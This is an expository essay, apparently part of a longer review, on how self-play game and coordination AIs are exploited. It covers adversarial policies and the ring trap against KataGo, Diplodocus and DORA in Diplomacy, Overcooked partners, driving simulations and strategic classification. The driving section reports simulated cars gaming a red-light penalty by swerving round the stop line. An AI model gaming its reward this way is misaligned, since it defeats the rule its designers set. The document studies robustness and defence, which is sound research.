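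Gleave's team called such an attacker an adversarial policy. When they retrained a victim against its attacker, the victim learned to resist that attacker, but a newly trained attacker beat it. The retrained victim also did worse against ordinary opponents.

These robots were clumsier than people, so their weakness might have reflected poor general ability. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it played far better than the best humans. They assumed that the attacker could show KataGo's network any position and see its output but could not inspect its weights, and that KataGo would not learn during the attack. Anyone with a copy of a program can meet these conditions. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

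The attacker trained much as KataGo had, except that it learned only from its own moves and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so its first opponents were earlier versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger opponent, first through later versions and then through versions with more search.

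The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, much as Timbers and colleagues' attacker had tricked AlphaZero. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and cost only 0.13% of KataGo's own training compute. Wang's team then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test. When they trained again with the rule in place, they got a second attacker with a completely different method, which also worked after they removed the rule:

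| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacker itself used 600.

Training it took 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. Wang's team estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) gave a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%.

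KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits, measured in the same way as OpenAI Five's, was at least about 0.95 out of 1. But OpenAI Five had lost to a stronger player, while KataGo lost to an attacker that was bad at Go. The attacker lost to a novice on Wang's team, and it ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, a Go server.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally, and amateurs beat the attacker. This cycle includes a superhuman program and an attacker that plays like a beginner, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger.

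### The trap

The attacker first builds a small group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring or capture the small group inside it, although either would usually be easy. Eventually the ring runs out of liberties, and the attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

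In one game that Wang's team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started to close in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a person might find after a few months of playing Go. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

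Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested a cause. To judge whether a group is safe, a network may learn to do something like walk along the group in every direction and add up the liberties and eyes it meets. The walk ends on an ordinary group, but on a ring it keeps going round and counts the same liberties two, three or four times, so a group that is nearly dead looks very safe.

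This is a guess about what happens inside the network, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues fits it well. They took positions with a complete ring and broke it by changing the colour of a stone or two. The change hardly affected the score and did not affect which groups were safe or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

More search helped KataGo up to a point. A Go expert on the team marked the last position where KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a good move in eight of the ten. But the fully trained attacker had been trained against much more search, and had learned to set traps that took more moves to play out. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came about 8.4 moves after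 the decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and then tried the method himself. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says that Pelrine was a 6-dan amateur when he played in tournaments, a strong player but not a professional. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time and had no connection to the team. He also beat it after giving it a head start of three stones, then five, then nine. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

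A sceptic could object, with some justification, that a computer, not a person, found this weakness after years of processor time, and that Pelrine copied the computer. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the trap before. A company that tested a system only by letting skilled people use it for three years could have missed a weakness this serious.

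Still, people had seen part of the problem, though nobody had turned it into a way of winning. lightvector recalled that other programs he tested a couple of years earlier also had great trouble with ring-shaped groups. By his account, the attacker was just the first program that someone had trained to play for such positions.

The objection also matters less once the method is public. Pelrine's method can be explained in a few sentences, and other people have since used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, whose code the Chinese company Tencent has not published. The computer attacker had trained only against KataGo and did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People could adapt the idea to a new opponent far better than the program that had discovered it. They also found new arrangements of the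 ring on their own, which Wu later added to KataGo's training.

This suggests that someone who wants to game a closed system could train an attacker on a similar open system, learn the trick from the attacker, and use it by hand. Using it takes skill, though, and a beginner who knew the trick would probably lose to KataGo elsewhere on the board before completing it.

### Three defences

Wu began to train KataGo on such positions in mid-December 2022. He picked positions from the attacker's games by hand and added contrasting pairs, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from one of these positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

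This worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo's network won 94.1% of its games against that attacker even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against recent networks, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues, a team that included Pelrine and several others from the first study, tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. They judged each defence by whether a new attacker, trained specifically against it, could still win:

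| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
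| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that a new one started from. Tseng's team estimated that KataGo needs about 64 visits to be superhuman, so every KataGo result in the table is against a superhuman player.

The first row shows a new kind of attack that did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly offered the attacker two stones, apparently on the assumption that it could take one back. The rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position, and the attacker arranged the stones so that this rule blocked the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then came back to life. KataGo's network had trained under this rule and received an input marking the moves it forbade.

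In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December network. By May, their win rates had fallen from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another attacker, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It learned to make a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The extra training took 293 processor-days, about 0.7% of what KataGo had used, so each new attack took little computation once an earlier one existed.

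#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo's 2022 network against the original attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and so on for nine rounds. The defending network played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to keep its general skill.

Given at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the ninth attacker still won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, with a ring around an unusually small inner group. Anyone who tested the defenders only on known attacks would have seen steady progress and missed this weakness. The team also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. Using 5% of the compute it took to train the defender, this attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits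 but only 4% at 4,096.

The defence did make it harder to develop an attack that still worked when the defender searched deeply. It also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since KataGo's original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used the same amount of search.

The attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. If someone found a way to train varied attackers with much less computing, a defender could face many more of them, and Tseng's team think this might eventually work. Nobody has yet shown how many attackers would be enough.

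#### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring points. Such a network might have difficulty recognising a large ring as one object. Tseng's team therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate any two parts of the board in a single layer.

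The program reached about the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits. After more training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The compute figure in the table is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, while the attacker carried over more than 2,200 from its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker took about 409 more, which is still nearly three quarters of the transformer's own training. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the same weakness, but not that attacking one takes little compute.

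*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates the two kinds of layer and was much less vulnerable to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues point out that it remained vulnerable. Its designers tested it on positions from the old attacker, and KataGo's 2023 network had also done well on that test before a new attacker beat it.

Tseng's team proposed a standard that none of these programs met. A program is not "human-robust" if an observer who knows how the game will go could find a decision where a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what is coming, would reliably and deliberately do much better than the program. In the ring positions, an amateur could almost always win by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

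### Why self-play left the weakness in place

The flaw persists largely because the positions that expose it are rare. lightvector estimated that the faulty way of counting liberties gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when the count is wrong, the ring often survives for some other reason, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a more difficult rule. Tesauro's warning about the positions that other players bring applies more strongly to Go, because it has no dice to vary the games.

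Adding examples has solved most of the problem but not all of it, which suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. But rings vary in size and in the number of liberties inside and outside, and the neighbouring groups may also be fighting each other. There are too many combinations to cover by hand, and the network does not generalize reliably from one to another. Wu said people are sometimes confused by these shapes at first but usually understand them after a few examples.

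The transformer experiment makes the type of network a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. The transformer was small and briefly trained, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might avoid the problem.

They regard self-play itself as a likely remaining cause. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge the ring as safe, so its owner does not defend it and the opponent does not attack it. On this view, positions that expose the mistake are rare partly because both sides make it. Two human players with different habits would be more likely to discover it.

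This explanation fits the evidence but rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. A direct test would train two otherwise identical programs, one against copies of itself and one against a varied set of opponents, and then attack both. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo did face opponents other than its own copies, but only one at a time, and each was a slightly altered version of the last.

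Training against strong copies may also remove accidental protection. At one stage of training, Wang and colleagues' attacker was getting better at beating KataGo's later networks but worse at beating an early one. Like a human beginner, the early network often made defensive moves it didn't need, and some of them happened to save its stones, though it probably recognized the trap no better than the later networks did. A stronger player learns that such moves waste time, which is true against an opponent who plays normally.

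### Do larger populations of opponents help?

In two small games, Czempin and Gleave compared plain self-play with training against a simpler population than AlphaStar's league. They trained a main policy against opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trained for 25 million steps, as long as the main policy did. They then froze the main policy and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

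In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers overtook policies trained by ordinary self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average. They needed almost twice as many steps against a policy trained with 80 opponents, but training those opponents took about 80 times as much computing. With more training, attackers eventually beat these policies too.

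The results were noisy, with only five victims and three attackers for each in a typical test. Some self-play policies were hard to exploit even without special training, while others were easy to exploit. With longer training, attackers also became less successful against self-play policies, probably because the attackers' training was unstable. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the real target. The defender knows which one, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. At first, Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful attack on policies from self-play. They then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game or the score. Attackers playing the defender could badly confuse the aggressor when there were 50 possible messages, but failed when there were fewer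 than 25. Self-play had not taught the aggressor to ignore the messages, as an ideal player would have.

Training against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and training against 16 did no better. Attackers now needed at least as many steps as the victim to gain any advantage. Czempin and Gleave suggest that a small population is enough for Simple Push because the game has only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the population size a game requires depends more on its number of different strategies than on its number of possible positions.

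It is unclear whether training against a population of opponents would fix this weakness in Go. The game has a great many strategies, and an opponent that starts from different random weights but learns by the same method may well misjudge rings of stones too. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo trained separately from KataGo, and both had the weakness. A population for Go would probably need some members whose only task is to find the others' mistakes, like AlphaStar's exploiters. Nobody has published a test of this at KataGo's level.

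### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to train and improve, and in mid-2026 the project released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says they misread complicated fights less often. They are much stronger than Tseng's transformer, so testing them could show whether that program fell for the trap because it was small. The newest network targeted by the attacks described above dates from May 2024. Wu told Go Magic that no one really knows how to make a network reliable in these positions. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website likewise describes Go networks in general as weaker with very large groups or races to capture.

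In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2-1 in Seoul after studying the program for months. He had a head start of two stones in each game. He lost the first game after making an error when his estimated chance of winning was above 99%, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

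Many experts had expected Shin to win at most one game against KataGo, and some analysts had thought he might need six stones. But the two stones he received were a large advantage, and he started the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Before the match, Shin said that beating such a program without a handicap was currently impossible. Afterwards, he said he was not confident of winning consistently even with two stones.

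Press accounts of the last game describe Shin securing territory and avoiding complicated fights, and do not mention a ring. Shin did notice a habit he could use, telling The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may have encouraged this, because a copy of KataGo would usually answer a desperate move correctly, while a tired person might not. Shin's study helped him keep a lead that the rules had given him, whereas Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a version of KataGo nine stones and won.

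## Diplomacy: several players and human conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province, carry another unit across water, or support a nearby unit, including one that belongs to another player. An attack needs more support than the defence, so players who cooperate do far better than those who fight alone. But only one player can win outright, and allies often turn on each other. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls this "a mix of teamwork and betrayal".

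The programs below play the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of the number of supply centres they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores always add up to 1, so seven equally good players average 1/7, or about 14.3%.

Diplomacy has seven players, so the minimax guarantee does not apply. Pluribus did well at six-player poker without that guarantee, but poker players have little reason to help one another.

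Suppose France and Germany each have a unit next to an enemy province, which a single unit defends. They take the province if one attacks and the other supports. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. Whichever country attacks, the arrangement is an equilibrium as long as both players prefer a successful attack to a failed one. A program that learned to play Germany in a group where France always attacks will offer useless support in a group where France expects Germany to attack. Players face similar choices throughout the game, including which province to attack and with whom.

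### One opponent, then six

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so a neural network proposes a short list for each player. DORA then uses regret matching to compute an approximate equilibrium among the listed options, with a second network estimating the value of the resulting positions. It also tries changing a few neighbouring orders at a time and adds any improvement to the list, much as double oracle does. Training adjusts both networks to match the results.

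The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee does apply. Top human players could play as many practice games against it as they liked before the official ones. DORA's average score over 26 games was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider the much harder side.

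DORA was still easy to exploit. When Bakhtin and colleagues froze it and trained a second program only to beat it, the attacker won 90.5% of games. Letting DORA search for extra orders during play reduced this only to 85.8%. As with OpenAI Five, a good record against people had not revealed a large weakness, though in this case the people had been able to practise.

For the seven-player game, DORA again learned from scratch. Each test game had one copy of one program playing against six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but kept using the original human-trained network to propose orders during training.

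| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11.0% among SearchBots is below the 14.3% that an equal player would average, but SearchBot did even worse among six DORAs, scoring almost nothing. Poor learning of the larger game therefore doesn't alone explain DORA's low score. A player's success depended heavily on whether the others shared its habits. The two versions of DORA are even better evidence of this, because they learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting points. Each did badly among copies of the other because self-play had settled on different habits each time.

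The enormous number of possible orders was probably not the main obstacle, since DORA had handled it well against top human players in the two-player game. The remaining difficulty came from having to work with other players. SearchBot is only a stand-in for people, but DORA later played against people too.

### Holding self-play close to human play

More self-play would not necessarily help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. If copies of a program had to invent a shared language, they would almost certainly not invent English, however long they trained.

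Their remedy, human-regularised self-play, starts with a network trained to predict the orders people give. For each action a, this human model gives a probability h(a). The program also estimates the action's value, Q(a), and chooses the policy π that maximises

average value − λ × [sum over a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/h(a))]

The sum in brackets is zero when π matches the human model and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much this distance costs. The solution is a simple formula:

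π(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With λ = 0.5, the first action gets a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of about 55% and 45%. With λ = 5, the program stays close to human habits and plays the better action only 12% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it plays the better action more than 99.9% of the time.

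The formula also helps the program choose between equilibria. If it is equally good for France or Germany to lead the attack, the Q terms cancel and the program keeps the human proportions. The copies then learn to cooperate the way people usually do. When one action is clearly better, the program can still depart from what people do.

Starting from human play and then training without a penalty for departing from it is less effective. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program trained this way drifted away from human play as it trained, and got worse at predicting people's moves. They therefore kept the human model fixed and penalized departures from it throughout training.

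Their program, Diplodocus, also allowed for differences between players. When predicting what everyone might do, it drew each player's λ at random, so that some players stuck closely to human habits and others mostly pursued their own score. It then chose its own orders with a low λ, usually 0.0001. Since scores run from 0 to 1, even a small gain in score then outweighs human habit. Diplodocus therefore used the human model mainly to predict the other players.

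### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. Two of the programs were versions of Diplodocus, and the "High" version stayed closer to human habits during training. The other two were BRBot, which had learned to do as well as possible against players who exactly followed the human model, and DORA, which had learned by self-play alone.

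| Program | Games | Average score (± standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country played. The best human in this group came second, with an average of 25% over 13 games. Two other people averaged more than either version of Diplodocus, but they played only three games between them.

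The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error. The tournament is good evidence for using a human model, but weak evidence that adding self-play is better than just training against that model. Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot in games among programs, averaging 28–29% to BRBot's 18%. But five of the eight baseline programs in those games planned in much the same way as Diplodocus, which may have helped it.

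Three experts then judged games from each program without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player. They thought DORA cooperated poorly and started fights with too many neighbours at once, and one expert noted that it did not allow for people being vindictive. In one game, DORA played Turkey and repeatedly left itself open to Russia, as though Russia would not attack.

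The tournament gave people little opportunity to game the programs. Players knew that each game included a program but not which player it was, so they could not easily study its habits from one game to the next. Anonymity also kept the six people in a game from agreeing to eliminate the program first, which no strategy could reliably withstand. The organisers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion, so there was no prize for finding a weakness, unlike in the poker matches.

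### When people change their habits

The experts noticed habits that a regular opponent might have exploited. One found it quite predictable what would make Diplodocus-Low change alliances, and called this "potentially exploitable". Another saw Diplodocus-High keep proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it, and often try to ally with a player who was attacking it. A neighbour could exploit this by attacking first and relying on Diplodocus to keep offering peace.

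A human model describes how people played when its designers collected the data. Suppose an opponent has a move worth 1 more than the alternative, but people used it only once in 1,000 past games. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives the move a probability of 0.7%. An opponent who has discovered its value can play it every time, and the program will be poorly prepared even though it estimated the move's value correctly.

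Diplodocus's mixture of λ values offers some protection. With λ = 0.1, the same formula predicts the move 96% of the time, so a program that allows for some opponents pursuing their own advantage will give the move significant weight. But this works only if the move is on the program's short list and the program estimates its value correctly. If the program undervalues a trick that people have rarely used, it will rate that trick as unlikely at every λ.

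The program can also change human conventions. Backgammon experts gave up slotting within a few years of seeing TD-Gammon's analysis, and a model trained on their older games would have kept predicting it. Designers can retrain a human model on recent games, but they have to keep collecting data, and the model will always lag behind the players. A high value of λ makes the program a better partner for people who follow the old conventions but leaves it less ready for people who have found something new.

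### Cooking with a partner

A simplified version of the video game Overcooked allows a more controlled comparison. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. These experiments are about cooperation rather than gaming, because both cooks get the same score and the human partner has no reason to look for the program's weaknesses.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why cooperation can be harder for self-play than competition. Expecting perfect play, which is cautious against an opponent, is risky with a partner. In a competitive game, a program might choose a move that earns 3 points if its opponent replies perfectly, and it may get 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it might choose a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but only 1 if the partner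 does something else.

The researchers trained one kind of program by self-play and another within a population of programs that learned together. For a third kind, they used about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens to build a model of human play, then trained a program to work well with that model. Sixty people each played in all five kitchens, with each person assigned just one of the three kinds of program.

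The program trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play program used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other.

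The differences were smaller with real people than with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people had learned to work around the programs' habits, which the simulated partner could not do. The human model that their own program trained with could not learn during a game either, so the program had no practice with partners who adapt.

They also considered whether the human model had helped only by exposing the program to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single program on many kitchens to see whether variety alone could close the gap. Later researchers have tried several kinds of variety.

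One approach, fictitious co-play (FCP), needs no human data. Designers train several self-play programs from different random starting points and save early, middle and late versions of each. A new program then learns to work with all of them. These partners differ in conventions and skill, but all are trained to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of what this leaves out. A person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup, and the FCP program ruins it by adding onions, because none of its training partners had preferred tomatoes.

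Another approach looks for training partners with different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four programs with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi, the program trained this way, scored above the average for a person playing with an expert human.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six self-play partners on computer-generated kitchens, saved versions of each from different stages of training, and trained a new program with all the saved versions. They then had 73 people play with this program and five others, including FCP and CoMeDi, in two kitchens. The new program scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. It also beat a program trained by ordinary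 self-play on many kitchens, which is close to the experiment Carroll's team had suggested.

Varied training can therefore make self-play much better at working with strangers. The study does not show whether variety can replace training on human data, because the 73 people did not play with a program trained that way. A population of helpful partners would also leave out the most important case for robustness to gaming, a person who gains when the program does badly.

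### Driving among people

Driving combines cooperation and conflict, since drivers compete for space at a junction but none of them wants a crash. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied human-regularised self-play to simulated traffic. The reward was 1 point for reaching a destination and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty kept the policy close to a model of human driving, and they varied how much driving data that model had learned from.

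They tested the results on 10,000 traffic scenes that the policies had not seen in training. The program controlled one car, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements:

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions caused by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Human-regularised self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
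| Human-regularised self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Imitation of human drivers | 52 days | 1.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut these collisions by about two thirds. The crashes were also less violent. About 23% of the collisions caused by the pure self-play program exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a regularised program. Serious injury becomes much more likely above that speed. The regularised car left more space and yielded more often, but with 30 minutes of data it also drove off the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

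No live person took part in this test. A recorded driver cannot react to the car, let alone learn that it yields readily and start cutting in front of it. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some programs directly against recorded traffic. These did even better in the recorded scenes, causing collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of them, but did worse when all the cars were copies of the same program. Fitting a system closely to recorded human behaviour can evidently make it worse at dealing with drivers who respond. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) applies human-regularised self-play to the cooperative card game Hanabi and likewise uses models of people as test partners.

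Cars trained by self-play without a human model can also learn to game the penalties used in training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised them for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. A model of human driving would discourage this manoeuvre, because people rarely make it.

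Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested programs with live people in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, but did not train the programs by human-regularised self-play. In their game, a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing. Each player loses points for changing speed, the first to cross gets a bonus, and a collision brings both a large penalty. Yang's team drew three principles from 3,456 encounters between people: make the outcome clear early, let one side claim priority while the other yields, and give way to whoever has the advantage in position or speed. They gave these principles to a language model and trained a smaller, faster program to copy its decisions.

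When a person played with one of these programs, the pair's total score was nearly four times as high as when the program came from a language model without the principles. It was also 43% higher than the total for two people. When copies of a program played each other, versions without the third principle did worse. Two identical players need some difference in their situations to decide who goes first, much as France and Germany need to agree on who attacks.

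Each encounter between people lasted about six seconds. Yang and colleagues rotated the pairs and hid partners' identities to limit learning from repeated games. A pedestrian who meets the same self-driving car every morning has much more time to learn when it will stop.

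## Tax and eligibility rules: simulating people who respond to the rule

A tax code or a lending rule can stay in force for years, and people can gain significant sums by learning how it works. Whoever designs such a rule has to predict how it will change people's behaviour.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem with an example from school admissions. Pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

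In their model, the designer moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives each set of features a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with true features x can then present features y instead, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so applicants change their features only if they can reach acceptable ones for less than 2. The designer wants decisions to match applicants' true features, and picks the rule f knowing how applicants will respond. Like the employer's ranking of CVs, this is not a zero-sum game.

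### A pass mark that people can fake

Suppose that people who honestly score 50 or more on a test are qualified, and the pass mark is 50. Passing is worth 10 to everyone, and each faked point reduces that gain by 1. Someone with a true score of 43 can fake 7 points to reach 50 and still gain 3. Everyone with a true score of 40 or more can pass without a net loss, although someone at exactly 40 gains nothing.

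Raising the mark to 60 restores the original cut, because faking is now worthwhile only for people with true scores above 50. But the new mark can harm honest applicants who qualify. An applicant with a true score of 52 fails unless she fakes 8 points, and faking that much cancels most of what she gains by passing.

A designer who retrains the rule on recent applicants will not reach 60. Suppose applicants are spread evenly across true scores. When the mark is 50, everyone with a true score between 40 and 50 presents exactly 50. Almost all of them are unqualified, so the designer raises the mark to 51. Applicants with true scores from 41 to 51 then present 51, and the designer raises the mark again. This stops at 55, when the applicants presenting exactly 55 have true scores between 45 and 55. Half of them are qualified, so the designer sees no reason in the latest data to go higher, and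 unqualified applicants between 45 and 50 keep passing. A designer who works out in advance how applicants will respond can set the mark at 60 from the start.

When a rule uses several features, retraining may never settle. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a rule that scores people on three behaviours, the most informative of which is also the easiest to fake, with numbers chosen to make gaming very damaging. With repeated retraining, the rule alternated between giving that behaviour a high weight and a low one, much like the learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each version had a squared error below 2 on the previous round's data, but even after a thousand rounds, the error rose above 1,000 once people responded to the new rule. A rule that allowed for the response from the start had an error of about 7.

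To set a pass mark that allows for faking, a rule's designers need to know what faking costs applicants. Suppose passing is worth 10 to everyone, and faking costs some applicants 0.5 a point and others 2. With a mark of 60, anyone in the first group with a true score of at least 40 can pass, while those in the second group need at least 55, so no single mark is right for both.

Even when the designer knows the costs, finding the best rule can be hard. It is easier when every set of features has a price and faking costs the difference in price, as with the books. Applicants then aim for the cheapest features that the rule accepts, so any rule works like a pass mark. For costs of this kind, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that comes as close as the designer likes to the best rule. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can do this for all costs unless P = NP, which most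 computer scientists doubt.

### The AI Economist

Another way to predict the response is to let simulated people learn it through self-play. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used this method to design income taxes.

The simulated economy has four workers on a small map. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. A worker's reward rises with the coins it holds and falls with the work it does, and each extra coin adds less than the one before. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the workers share the revenue equally. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skills.

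The planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when all workers own the same amount. An economy that produces 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores the same as one that produces 625 coins with an equality of 0.8.

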